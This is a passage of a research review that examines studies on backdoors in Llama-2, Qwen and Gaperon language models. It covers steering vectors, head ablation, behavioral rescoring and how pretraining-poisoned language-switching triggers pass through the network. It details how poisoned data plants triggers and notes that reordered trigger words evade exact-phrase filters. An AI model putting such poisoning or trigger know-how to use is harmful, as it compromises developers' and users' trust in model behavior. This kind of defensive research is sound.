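| Llama-2, jailbreak | 0.00 | 85.16 | 6.71 | 75.78 | 0.39 | 71.41 |
| Qwen, label change | 0.00 | 100.0 | 0.65 | 91.94 | 0.00 | 89.68 |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 0.00 | 48.05 | 3.59 | 100.0 | 25.00 | 93.36 |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 0.00 | 26.56 | 0.63 | 78.91 | 55.86 | 73.13 |

Subtracting the vector brought rates below 5% for all three Llama-2 backdoors and for Qwen's label change. On Qwen's other two backdoors, it left a quarter of the refusals and more than half of the successful jailbreaks in place. Adding it reached 100% in one of the six cases and averaged 62% across them.

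Yu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's results are weaker because it uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share key and value weights to save memory. This could make it harder to isolate one head's contribution. But the vector completely controlled Qwen's label change despite the shared weights, so the kind of backdoor must matter as well.

In two cases, adding the vector worked better than the trigger. Llama-2 complied with 85.16% of harmful requests with the vector and 75.78% with the trigger. For Qwen's label change, the rates were 100% with the vector and 91.94% with the trigger. The vector may be a stronger signal because it adds the heads' full average output on top of their existing output. The jailbreak rate may also be inflated, since garbled text would count as a success. The random vectors also had their largest effect on the jailbreak, 6.71%.

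Adding the vector for the fixed refusal made Llama-2 give the exact planted phrase on 66.02% of harmless instructions without the trigger, compared with 1.25% for random vectors. A damaged model would be unlikely to produce that sentence by accident, so the vector contains something that leads to the planted wording. It is less clear whether that is the backdoor's own signal or a more general push towards refusing, because the fine-tuned model may have learned to phrase any refusal that way.

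### Noise and the choice of layer

Rates from a few hundred prompts are imprecise. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) treats jailbreak results as a binomial trial, as if each prompt were a toss of a biased coin, and argues that the usual sets of 100 to 500 prompts are too noisy to compare systems reliably. For a rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

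After subtraction, Qwen's jailbreak rate on 256 prompts was 55.86%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The fall from 78.91% is well outside that margin, and so is the gap to the random vectors' 73.13%. The label-change results are much less precise if they come from only 62 articles. In that case, 48.39% is 30 articles, and the margin is about 12 points. The main pattern holds despite these margins, but differences of a few points between rows could be due to chance.

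A more important caveat is that the researchers chose the layer using the same prompts they report results on. Each figure in the table is the highest or lowest rate across all the layers where they tried the vector, so someone who had to fix the layer in advance would probably get a worse result. The researchers also used the best layer for the random vectors, so the comparison with them is fair.

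The random heads are a good control because they show that adding or subtracting the sum of an arbitrary set of 32 heads isn't enough. But the researchers don't say whether they scaled the random vectors to the length of the backdoor vector. If the top 32 heads write unusually large outputs, part of the difference could come from size. A random direction scaled to the same length would have tested for that.

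Building the vector also takes knowledge that a defender usually lacks. Ranking the heads requires knowing the planted output, and averaging their outputs requires triggered inputs. A defender who has both could simply filter out the trigger, so the vector is more useful for studying a known backdoor than for removing an unknown one.

### Early layers for adding, middle layers for subtracting

Adding the vector worked best at early layers (3 and 5), and subtracting it worked best at middle layers (16 and 17). For Llama-2's jailbreak, the researchers added the vector at layer 5 and subtracted it at layer 16. After layer 27, neither operation had much effect on any of the backdoors. Yu and colleagues conclude that the vector represents features of early and middle layers, and that the backdoor works like a switch that later layers respond to.

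The difference between adding and subtracting the vector would make sense if the trigger's information reaches the last token only by the middle layers. Before then, the information would still be mostly at the trigger's own position, so the last token would contain little of it to subtract, and subtracting at layer 5 wouldn't stop attention heads from copying it there later. Adding the vector doesn't depend on this copying because it supplies the signal directly, and adding it earlier lets more layers act on it. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. That would require measuring what the last token contains at each layer.

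Adding the vector after layer 27 has no effect, which is odd given the head scores. The vector for Llama-2's refusal presumably includes the output of the high-scoring head in layer 30, so adding it late should push the model directly towards the refusal. The most likely explanation is again that a head can score highly while the refusal's first word remains improbable.

Subtracting the vector also had a much larger effect than removing the heads. Setting the same 32 heads to zero left refusal at 69.53% in Llama-2 and 90.62% in Qwen, while subtracting the sum of their average outputs lowered it to 4.69% and 25.00%. The exception was Qwen's jailbreak, where removing the heads gave 54.30% and subtracting the vector gave 55.86%. If the backdoor worked only through what those heads write, the two edits should have had similar effects, since both cancel the heads' average contribution. But subtracting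 at layer 20, for example, also pushes the residual stream outside its usual range before the later heads have written anything, so layers 21 onwards receive unfamiliar input. Some of subtraction's success may come from this disturbance rather than from removing the backdoor signal.

### One vector is not yet one direction

At first sight, the result looks like strong support for a compact mechanism. The same vector turned a planted behavior on or off for every input, at a single position and layer. It brought four of the six backdoors below 5%, which a fixed vector could not have done if each triggered input needed its own correction. The inputs must therefore share something that an average can capture.

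That is weaker than showing that the backdoor lies along one direction. Unlike directional ablation, subtracting $V_b$ removes the same amount from every input, so inputs with less than the average end up with a negative amount, and inputs with more keep some.

The sum may also mix several features. In a two-dimensional example, some of the 32 heads together write (3, 0), which means "the trigger is present", and the others write (0, 4), which means "begin with a short sentence". The backdoor vector is (3, 4). On a triggered input where the second group writes nothing, the stream contains (3, 0), and subtracting the vector gives (0, −4). This removes the trigger feature but gives the other feature a value that it may never take in ordinary use. Ablating the vector's direction, (0.6, 0.8), instead removes 1.8 units along it and gives (1.92, −1.44), so nearly two thirds of the trigger feature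 remains. A researcher who saw only that the subtraction worked would not know that the backdoor's own direction was (1, 0).

To help separate these cases, the researchers could have subtracted the outputs of the early heads and the late heads separately, or replaced the average triggered outputs with differences between triggered and untriggered averages. If a much smaller vector had worked just as well, the case for a single feature would be stronger.

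The head scores measure the probability of one exact output, so they favor heads that promote the wording "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." over heads that make the model refuse in general. The success rate for that backdoor is also measured by checking for this string, so a vector that only changes the wording would pass the test.

### Reading the answers

The independent researcher tested this as a project for a course in technical AI safety. The reproduction covers only the fixed refusal and uses the same two models, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with example answers. According to the researcher, the original study measured success on inputs that it had also used in fine-tuning, so the researcher added 256 Alpaca instructions that the models had not seen.

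The first step was to repeat the head ablation with the original scoring. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs that still produced the exact phrase.

| Heads removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuning inputs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91.01 | 89.84 | 93.75 | 80.85 |
| Qwen, held-out inputs | 99.22 | 98.83 | 99.22 | 84.37 | 82.81 | 84.77 | 74.22 |
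| Llama-2, held-out inputs | 99.61 | 99.61 | 99.61 | 99.61 | 98.83 | 98.05 | 65.23 |

These numbers are close to the original ones, and the ablation works slightly better on unseen instructions. The study therefore replicates on the exact-phrase measure.

But 89 of Llama-2's 256 held-out answers after the removal of 32 heads lacked the exact phrase, and 58 answers contained some variation on "We are sorry". The exact-phrase score had counted them as cures. To score the answers by what they do, the researcher sorted each one into four categories:

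- Good: an appropriate and accurate answer.
- Strange: an appropriate answer with something irrelevant added, or with small typos.
- Wrong: an answer with a false statement, or one that misses the question or ignores an instruction.
- Refused: an explicit refusal or a made-up excuse.

The head ablations alone produced 3,584 answers (256 instructions, seven different numbers of ablated heads, with and without the trigger), too many to sort by hand. The researcher used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to classify them, giving it the category definitions and a few examples. It received all the answers to one instruction together so that it would classify identical or nearly identical answers the same way.

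As a check, the researcher sorted 280 of the answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 256 (91.4%). After reading the judge's reasoning on the other 24, the researcher decided that the judge was wrong on 13 and that their own sorting was wrong on 11. By that count, the judge was 95.4% accurate and the researcher 96.1%. Both figures are a little high, because the researcher settled the disagreements after seeing the judge's arguments, and because any mistakes that both made were counted as correct. The judge is still accurate enough to measure differences as large as the ones below.

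With the new scoring, Llama-2's attack success rate after 32 heads were removed was about 99%, not 65%. The ablation had removed only about 1% of the backdoor, not about 30% as it first appeared. For Qwen, the ablation increased the number of good answers, but also the number of wrong ones.

Llama-2's refusal had seemed to survive the loss of 16 heads and partly fail at 32. It now seems to survive the loss of all 32, though it opens with different words. Apparently the top-scoring heads contribute to the wording, while the refusal itself comes from elsewhere in the model or from a larger group of heads that includes backups.

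### The behavioral attack success rate

The reproduction of the vector experiment also matched the original on the exact-phrase measure. For Llama-2, subtracting the vector brought the rate below 5%, and the best layer was 20, as in the original results for this backdoor. Yu and colleagues mention layers 16 and 17 as a summary over several backdoors. For Qwen, the vector worked best in layers 15 to 21.

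At layer 20, however, 69.5% of Llama-2's answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." The subtraction had removed little more than the words "I am" from the beginning of the refusal. A plausible reason is that the edit acts on the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. If the vector largely encodes "start with *I*", subtracting it makes "Sorry" the most likely first word, and the rest of the refusal follows.

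The researcher wanted a measure that would give full marks only for a return to normal. A poisoned model doesn't answer every ordinary request well, so the standard should be how often it does so without the trigger. This gives the behavioral attack success rate, or BASR:

$$\text{BASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers to triggered inputs after the edit}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the trigger}}.$$

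If a model answers as well with the trigger as without it, the BASR is 0%. If the trigger turns a random half of its answers into the planted phrase, both the BASR and the ordinary success rate are 50%. If it turns them into differently worded refusals instead, the ordinary rate is 0% but the BASR is still 50%.

For Llama-2, the share of good answers after subtraction at the best layer was 30.47%, compared with an expected 65.63%:

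$$\text{BASR} = 1 - \frac{30.47}{65.63} = 53.6\%.$$

In counts, that is 78 good answers where 168 were expected. For Qwen, the figures are 53 and 189.

| Model | Good answers after subtraction | Good answers expected | BASR before | BASR after | Reduction in BASR | Reduction in exact phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 30.47% | 65.63% | 100.00% | 53.6% | 46.4 points | about 95 points |
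| Qwen | 20.70% | 73.83% | 99.47% | 72.0% | 27.5 points | 75 points |

The apparent 95% and 75% reductions therefore become 46% and 28%. With 256 instructions, each new figure has a margin of error of somewhat less than 10 points if the two shares are treated as independent samples, so the gap between the two scorings is too large to be noise.

Even the 46% overstates how well the method would have worked for a defender. It comes from layer 11, where Llama-2 gave the most good answers. At layer 20, the best layer by the exact-phrase score, good answers were about ten times rarer, at roughly 3% of all answers. That would make the BASR about 95% and the reduction only about 5 points. Refusals were also less than half as common at layer 11 as at layer 20.

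Subtracting the same vector works better at layer 11 than at layer 20. This suggests that subtracting it early enough can interfere with the decision to refuse, whereas subtracting it at layer 20 mostly changes the wording of a refusal the model was already going to give. The result fits the original finding that the vector acts on early and middle layers, but it puts the useful point for subtraction several layers earlier.

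The BASR doesn't separate the survival of the backdoor from damage caused by the edit, because it counts a wrong answer the same as a refusal. An edit that removed the backdoor completely but left the model making frequent typos would still have a high BASR, since "strange" answers don't count as good. Reporting refusals separately, as the reproduction also does, helps with this problem. The BASR also compares only totals. As the researcher points out, it can't show whether the backdoor replaced an answer that would have been wrong anyway.

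### The cost on ordinary inputs

A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to edit the model for every request, so the effect on untriggered inputs matters at least as much as on triggered ones. The researcher also ablated the heads on ordinary instructions and sorted the answers the same way.

Removing two or more heads from Qwen made it give more wrong answers and begin to refuse harmless requests, but by the exact-phrase score, the backdoor weakened only once four were removed. In Llama-2, only removing 32 heads affected the backdoor, and ordinary answers got worse at about the same point. The researcher found no number of heads in either model whose removal weakened the backdoor without making ordinary answers worse. The researcher calls this an "alignment tax" but cautions that it may not apply to larger or more capable models.

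If these heads make the model refuse, removing them should make refusals rarer, so the new refusals are strange. One possibility is that in an ordinary run, some of the heads carry information from the instruction that the model needs to answer normally, and without it the model falls back on the refusal that fine-tuning made easy. Another is that the refusals are a symptom of general damage. Either way, the heads with the highest backdoor scores also contribute to the model's normal behavior.

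Removing one head from Qwen instead slightly improved its ordinary answers. Fine-tuning had made Qwen worse than the original model because the Alpaca answers are uneven in quality. The researcher guesses, with low confidence, that the head contributed to the decline.

Subtracting the vector is the more promising of the two edits, but neither the original study nor the reproduction measured its effect on untriggered inputs, the test that matters most to a defender. The vector includes the heads' usual output as well as the trigger's effect on it, so subtracting it from an ordinary run could well do harm.

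### The reviewers' objection and the published version

ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, rejected the paper a few weeks before the researcher finished the reproduction. One reviewer objected that the paper did not report how the edits affect the model's usability or general performance, and that reducing the success rate to zero is trivial if neither matters. The reproduction is largely an answer to that objection.

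*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) asked whether a low attack success rate after safety tuning, which is further training to clean a backdoored model, shows that the model has lost the backdoor features. A low rate after subtracting a vector from the activations is even weaker evidence of this, because the weights are unchanged and the backdoor returns as soon as the subtraction stops.

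The ICML version by Yu and colleagues came out after the reproduction. Its abstract repeats the claims of about 100% and about 0% but gives no figure for usability. They don't appear to have responded publicly to the reproduction. The later SafeSeek paper, by some of the same researchers, did include the kind of check the reviewer had asked for.

### How far the criticism reaches

The reproduction tested only one of the three backdoors, the one for which exact-phrase scoring is most fragile. Scoring for the label change has a similar but smaller weakness. An article counts as cured if the model gives any label other than the planted one, so a sports story labeled "Business" would pass. Checking for the correct label would have caught such errors without a judge.

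The jailbreak backdoor is different because it makes the model comply with harmful requests, which an intact model should refuse. A refusal in new words is therefore a real cure, and Llama-2's 0.39% after subtraction may well reflect one, provided that the list of refusal phrases catches only real refusals. As with the ablations, nobody has reported whether the edited model also refuses harmless requests.

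The reproduction also used only one fine-tuned copy of each model, and because the training data was poor, the models gave good answers to only about two thirds to three quarters of ordinary requests even before the edits. The researcher noticed that the backdoor also responds to inputs similar in meaning to the trigger, but did not test how the edits affect those. Both studies set heads to zero, and mean ablation might harm performance on ordinary inputs less. The researcher lists mean ablation among the next things to try, along with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA and a vector built without the head scores.

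## February 2026: Language-switching triggers and the heads they share with ordinary language

Removing the highest-scoring backdoor heads from Llama-2 and Qwen also made the models' ordinary answers worse, which could happen if a backdoor works partly through heads that the model already uses for other purposes. Lasnier and colleagues looked for this kind of reuse in the Gaperon models. They ranked each model's attention heads by how strongly they signal the trigger for French or German, and separately by how strongly they signal French or German in ordinary text. The two rankings shared three to six of their top ten heads.

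The researchers conclude that triggers take over existing language components instead of forming their own circuits. The overlap between the heads used by triggers and those used by ordinary language is far above chance, but the clearest cases are near the end of the network, where the model is already preparing its next word. This is much better evidence that the two share an output stage than that existing parts of the model recognize the trigger.

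### A backdoor from pretraining

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gaperon* how they trained the models and planted the triggers. The training data was 54–65% English, 24–39% French and 8–14% computer code. The two triggers, one for French and one for German, are each three Latin words long. For each trigger, the researchers used 25,600 texts that begin in English, contain the trigger and continue in the other language. They spread these texts through the training data so that the model saw each one only once.

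The table gives the attack success rate, which here is the share of 1,000 new English web passages that the model continues in the target language when the trigger is present. Lasnier and colleagues call the smallest model the 1B model, though it has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Training tokens | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 16 | 512 | 3 trillion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
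| 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 4 trillion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 40 | 1,280 | 2 trillion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

These backdoors are a useful test case because the model learned them during pretraining. Yu and colleagues planted theirs by fine-tuning finished chat models on a small, heavily poisoned dataset. Gaperon was trained on each poisoned text once, among trillions of tokens, while it was still learning English and French. This is closer to what an attacker could achieve by publishing poisoned pages on the web, and it may give the backdoor a different form inside the model.

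Because switching languages is harmless, developers can also release the models to everyone. Researchers can study the backdoor in a model that only continues text, whereas a jailbreak trigger makes sense only in a model that has already learned to refuse. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) makes a similar point about a switch from English to German, which researchers can measure during pretraining without any fine-tuning.

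There are few alternatives to Gaperon. The pretraining data of Apertus, another open model family, also contains a trigger for German, but Antoun and colleagues couldn't get the released models to respond to it reliably. They suspect that 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, were too few.

### Two rankings of the same heads

Lasnier and colleagues took 1,000 English passages from a collection of web text, all from after the models' training cutoff. They split each passage into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation. A separate language model, Qwen3-32B, translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. With these materials they set up two comparisons, shown here for French:

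| | Clean input | Corrupted input | Text that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger heads | English context and the real trigger | The same context and a fake trigger | French |
| Language heads | French context | The same context in English | French |

In the first comparison, the fake trigger was chosen at random from ten matched Latin phrases to average out any associations a single phrase might have. The second comparison uses no trigger. It finds heads that carry the information that the text is in French and should continue in French.

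In both comparisons, the researchers patched each head's average output on the clean inputs into the corrupted runs, one head at a time. The score is the resulting change in the log probability of $y$, the first token of the French continuation:

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \tilde x,\ a \leftarrow \bar a) - \log p(y \mid \tilde x).$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the corrupted input, $a$ is the head's own output and $\bar a$ is the average that replaces it. If the patch raises the token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers kept the ten highest-scoring heads in each ranking because at most ten stood out.

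They repeated the second comparison for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in Gaperon. Many of the same heads ranked highest, so these heads can't be a side effect of the poisoned texts that switch to French or German.

### Counting the shared heads

The Jaccard index measures how much two sets overlap. It divides the number of members they share by the number of different members in the two sets together:

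$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two lists of ten heads that share five contain 15 different heads between them, so the index is 5/15, or 0.33. If they share six, it is 6/14, or 0.43. An index of 0.33 therefore means that half of the heads in each list are also in the other.

In the 8B model, the index is 0.33 between the French trigger heads and the French language heads, and 0.43 for German. Across the three model sizes it ranges from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. The overlap between the two triggers' heads grows with model size, from three heads at 1B (0.18) to five at 8B (0.33) and six at 24B (0.43). French trigger heads also overlap with German language heads. The shared heads seem to encode which language comes next, whatever that language is.

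If the two lists were drawn at random from the 8B model's 1,024 heads, they would share about 0.1 heads on average, and the expected index would be about 0.005. Lasnier and colleagues put the expected index below 0.01 for all three models. They calculate that the probability of five or more heads overlapping by chance is less than one in a million.

But random draws are a weak baseline, because some heads may matter for almost any task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. With one of their two extraction methods, circuits for different tasks overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task almost as much as removing its own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. These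 circuits beat random sets of components on most tasks, but we learn little about any particular task from them.

Li and Subramani's 0.56 isn't directly comparable with Gaperon's 0.33, because MLP layers account for much of the 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, the one model they examined closely, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. Lasnier and colleagues compared only heads. Their lists also contain about 1% of the heads in the 8B model, whereas Li and Subramani started from the top 10% of components. Still, the top heads for an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, would have been a better baseline than random heads. If those heads had also included five from the trigger list, the overlap would be weak evidence of a link to language.

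*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) offers a rough comparison from two tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and giving the color of an object mentioned in the prompt. Both require copying a word from earlier text. The top ten heads for the two tasks had five in common in GPT-2 Large, an index of 0.33, and none in GPT-2 XL. Two ordinary tasks that are somewhat alike can therefore have an index of 0.33, but they don't always.

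The index also depends on the cutoff at ten heads. It counts the first and tenth heads equally, and it changes if two heads swap places across the cutoff. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), the top-ten lists of two versions of a model had an index of 0.55 to 0.67, which fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between heads at random. Exact ties are unlikely in Gaperon, where the scores are averages over many passages, but near-ties could affect the 1B model, whose results for the French trigger were noisy.

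### What a shared head writes

A head can appear on both lists but act differently in the two settings. To check for this, Lasnier and colleagues took the most strongly shared head in each model and measured the cosine similarity between its average output after the trigger and its average output after an ordinary context in the same language.

The similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six cases, and 0.13 for French in the 1B model. Between French and German it was closer to zero. A shared head's output is therefore specific to the language, and the trigger makes that output similar to what the head produces on ordinary text in that language. This is better evidence of reuse than the overlap in heads alone.

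The match is far from complete, though. For French at 8B, the similarity is 0.37, so only about 14% (0.37²) of the squared length of the head's average output after the trigger lies along its average output after French text. Some of the difference could come from the context, which is English in the first case and French in the second.

### Early formation at the last trigger token

Lasnier and colleagues also patched the whole residual stream, one layer and trigger token at a time, from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, this time using each passage's own activations instead of averages. The information that distinguishes the real trigger formed after 7.5% to 25% of the model's layers. In the 8B model, it was in place at the last trigger token by about layer 4. In the 24B model, which has 40 layers, it formed within the first four to seven. The researchers suggest that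 recognition may always take place in the first few layers, however deep the model is, but this is a guess based on only three model sizes.

The German trigger in the 1B model is an exception. Its representation first appeared at a token in the middle of the trigger and moved to the last trigger token only around layer 12 of 16. The researchers think an induction head may have copied the representation there. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The two-stage pattern did not occur in the larger models.

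### Removing the shared heads

To find out whether the model also needs the shared heads, Lasnier and colleagues ablated them and measured the perplexity of the foreign-language continuation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers subtracted the perplexity after ablating the same number of random heads.

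For German, ablating the shared heads raised perplexity in all three models, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. The increase ranged from about 0.2 to 50 and was much larger in the 1B and 24B models than in the 8B model. The researchers have no clear explanation for this difference. For French, ablation had a noticeable effect in the 1B model but almost none in the 8B and 24B models.

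Their explanation is that Gaperon learned from so much French that French became a default mode, with redundant routes that compensate for the lost heads. This fits Kulumba and colleagues' estimate that German made up less than 1% of the training tokens. Model size probably matters too. The 1B model also learned from a lot of French, but it has only 512 heads and so presumably less room for backup routes.

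As with Llama-2's fixed refusal, the highest-scoring heads for French are not the ones the backdoor needs. Lasnier and colleagues caution that their heads may be necessary but not sufficient. For French in the larger models, the results suggest the opposite, because the heads can raise the probability of French but the model does not need them.

Perplexity is also an insensitive measure of a language switch, because the switch happens at the first token and perplexity averages over the whole continuation. After a few French words, the preceding text is enough for the model to continue in French. Suppose an ablation lowers the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.005, which would usually prevent the switch. If the continuation has 30 tokens and the others are unaffected, perplexity rises by only about 17%. Reporting how often the ablated models still switched languages would have settled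 whether the French trigger survived. A change in the first token alone would not easily explain the increases in German perplexity, so those heads probably help the model write German in general.

### Does the trigger reuse an existing circuit?

Lasnier and colleagues write in the abstract of their ICML 2026 workshop paper that triggers "do not form new circuits", but in the discussion section they say more cautiously that triggers co-opt some of the heads that encode language. Only the second claim follows from the head overlap, because both rankings score heads by the same effect, how much they raise the probability of the first French word.

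A model could have three relevant heads. Head A recognizes the trigger, head B recognizes that the preceding text is French, and head C, in a late layer, raises the probability of French words when it detects a signal from either. Patching C raises the French token's probability in both comparisons, so C is on both lists. If the poisoned texts created head A, the model has a new circuit for recognizing the trigger, but the overlap between the lists can't show this. The ten fake triggers don't help here, because A and C respond to the real trigger and not to the fake ones.

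The depth of the heads suggests that Gaperon is somewhat like this. For French in the 8B model, the most obvious shared heads are head 17 of layer 27 and heads 0 and 2 of layer 30, and most trigger heads are in the last third of the network. But the trigger's information has already reached the last trigger token by about layer 4, so heads in the first few layers must have moved it there. Kulumba and colleagues found that this early work is spread across many heads with small effects, which a top-ten list of single heads would tend to miss.

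The late-layer features that Antoun and colleagues studied are consistent with this account, since they take part in the final step towards French without controlling the backdoor. When the researchers removed all their selected features after the last layer of the 8B model, the share of French continuations rose from 71% to 77%.

They also looked for features that both triggers activate but that are rarely active on translation requests or normal training text. In the 1B model, no feature met their threshold for both the French and the German trigger. In the 8B model, shared features appeared in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare. This suggests that the larger model detects triggers with a component separate from its ordinary language features, which would count against the strong version of the reuse claim. However, their controls did not include fake Latin phrases, so some of these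 features may respond to any unusual Latin at the end of an English passage.

It is also unknown whether the language heads existed before the trigger. The Italian and Spanish results suggest that they would have developed anyway, but there is no unpoisoned version of Gaperon to compare against. Godey and colleagues planned to release hundreds of checkpoints saved during training. Applying both rankings to these would show whether the language heads appeared before the trigger began to use them.

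Even a shared output stage may occur only in backdoors that redirect an ability the model already has. Gaperon can already generate French, so the trigger only has to select it. A backdoor that produces one fixed sentence may need more components of its own. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing heads in the same way.

### Editing heads that ordinary language needs

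If a backdoor and ordinary language share heads, deleting those heads is a poor defense. In Gaperon, deleting them weakened the German trigger but also made the models' ordinary German worse. In the larger models, deleting the shared heads for French affected neither the trigger nor ordinary French.

Removing these heads could harm other languages too, because Gaperon's top language heads are largely the same for French, German, Italian and Spanish. In other multilingual models, *Focusing on Language* (2025) set aside the heads that serve languages in general, then switched off the 2% of heads that mattered most to one language. This raised perplexity more than switching off random heads did. Removing the general heads, which the Gaperon triggers appear to use, might well do wider damage.

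Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the known language heads for hijacked signals instead. A French signal after an English passage would be suspicious, but a request to translate the passage into French also produces one. A monitor would have to distinguish the trigger from the translation request, and the difference is more likely to be in the early layers that process the trigger than in the late heads.

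Another option is to train the model to ignore a trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, trained Gaperon-8B for 20 steps on ordinary English text in which 1% of the samples contained a trigger but then continued normally. Training it to ignore either language trigger also disabled the other. It also weakened a third backdoor, which the researchers had added after pretraining to make the model write only in lowercase. This method doesn't require locating any heads, and a defender could use it against an unknown trigger by planting a new backdoor and then removing it.

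The two triggers evidently depend on related parts of the model, but the experiment doesn't show whether those parts recognize triggers or produce the foreign text. All eight triggers that Bouger and colleagues studied were sequences of three unusual words, so the training may have taught the model to ignore such phrases. In Llama-3.1-8B, backdoors that make the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived training that removed other kinds of backdoor. The general ability tests were all in English, so the training's effect on Gaperon's ordinary French is unknown.

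## May 2026: The path of one trigger through an 8-billion-parameter model

By about layer 4 of Gaperon-8B, the information that distinguishes the real French trigger from a fake one has reached the last trigger token. Yet most of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues ranked highest are in the last third of the network. Kulumba and colleagues, from the same research group, traced what happens in between and divided the route into three phases. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 assemble the trigger's information at the last position. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that a detector for French doesn't pick up, and the MLP in layer 31 turns it into French. (Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 31 is the last.)

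The evidence for the first and last phases is fairly good. It is weaker for two claims about the middle, that the signal is orthogonal (at right angles) to ordinary French and that it can travel only through one position. Both results depend partly on the prompts being English passages that end in the trigger.

### Three words in almost any order

The main experiments use 100 English passages from the pretraining data, each followed by the trigger. For the corrupted runs, the researchers replaced the embeddings of the nine trigger tokens with random noise and averaged the results over five noise samples per prompt. They scored most experiments by how much of the logit difference between French and English words they recovered.

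They also tested how exact the trigger has to be. It consists of three words of three tokens each, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", labeled A, B and C. The table gives the rate at which each word order switched the model to French.

| Word order | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

The poisoned training texts contained the trigger words in only one order, but five of the six possible orders work at least 96% of the time. A filter for the exact phrase would therefore miss several variants that work almost as well.

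Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries removes nearly all the effect. The median logit difference is 5.5 with the trigger, −0.5 with the shuffled tokens and −0.7 with no trigger. French outweighs English on 98% of triggered prompts and 12% of shuffled ones. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that attention heads first combine the tokens of each word, which requires the right token order, and then add the three words together. Because a sum doesn't depend on order, the sequence of the words hardly matters.

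The reversed phrase, C B A, is a problem for this account because a plain sum would not depend on word order. The researchers suggest that reversal may put the words at positions that conflict with what later heads are tuned to. If the words' contributions simply add up, leaving one out should weaken the signal by about that word's share, but the paper reports no test with only one or two of the words.

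### How the trigger reaches the last position

To see when the trigger's signal reaches the last position, the researchers copied the residual stream at that position from the triggered run into the corrupted run, one layer at a time. Recovery followed an S-shaped curve, rising most steeply at layers 4 and 5. When they restored all the trigger positions instead, recovery was necessarily about 100% from layer 0. The trigger's information is therefore already in the embeddings, and attention heads bring it to the last position over several layers.

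They then patched the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time. The strongest head (head 24 of layer 5) and its neighbors each recovered only 2–3%. The top ten heads together accounted for 20–25%. In the same test with shuffled tokens, all 128 effects were close to zero.

The paper's introduction describes the assembly as distributed over about ten heads, but those ten account for at most a quarter of the effect. Either many other heads each contribute a little, or the heads depend on one another and have little effect when patched alone. Patching progressively larger groups of heads would distinguish between these explanations.

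The attention weights give some idea of what these heads copy. In layers 3 to 6, the last trigger token attends mostly to the last four tokens of the trigger, which are the end of the second word and all of the third, with peak weights of about 0.10 to 0.12. The first word gets little direct attention, so its information probably reaches the last position through a later token that already carries it.

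An experiment in the appendix supports this idea. It blocked attention to the trigger positions by zeroing the stored keys and values there in different sets of layers. Layers 0 and 17 were critical. Blocking attention from layer 0 onwards kept the logit difference deeply negative, however many layers were blocked. Blocking only the late layers had no effect, but extending the block back to layer 17 gradually weakened the signal.

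Neither layer fits neatly into the three phases. Layer 0 comes before the assembly phase and was not part of the head-by-head search, and layer 17 comes ten layers after assembly is supposed to end. If heads in layer 17 still copy something from the trigger's earlier tokens, the last position doesn't yet contain everything. But heads at the last trigger token can also attend to that token itself. If the researchers blocked that attention too, layer 17 may only be reworking what had already arrived.

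### Is the signal orthogonal to French?

In the second phase, the signal stays at the last position through the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe for each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognized ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, especially layers 17 to 26, and close to 1 at the last layer. But replacing the vector at the last position with its corrupted version at any of these layers stopped the switch to French, so the signal is present even where the probes classify the vector as English.

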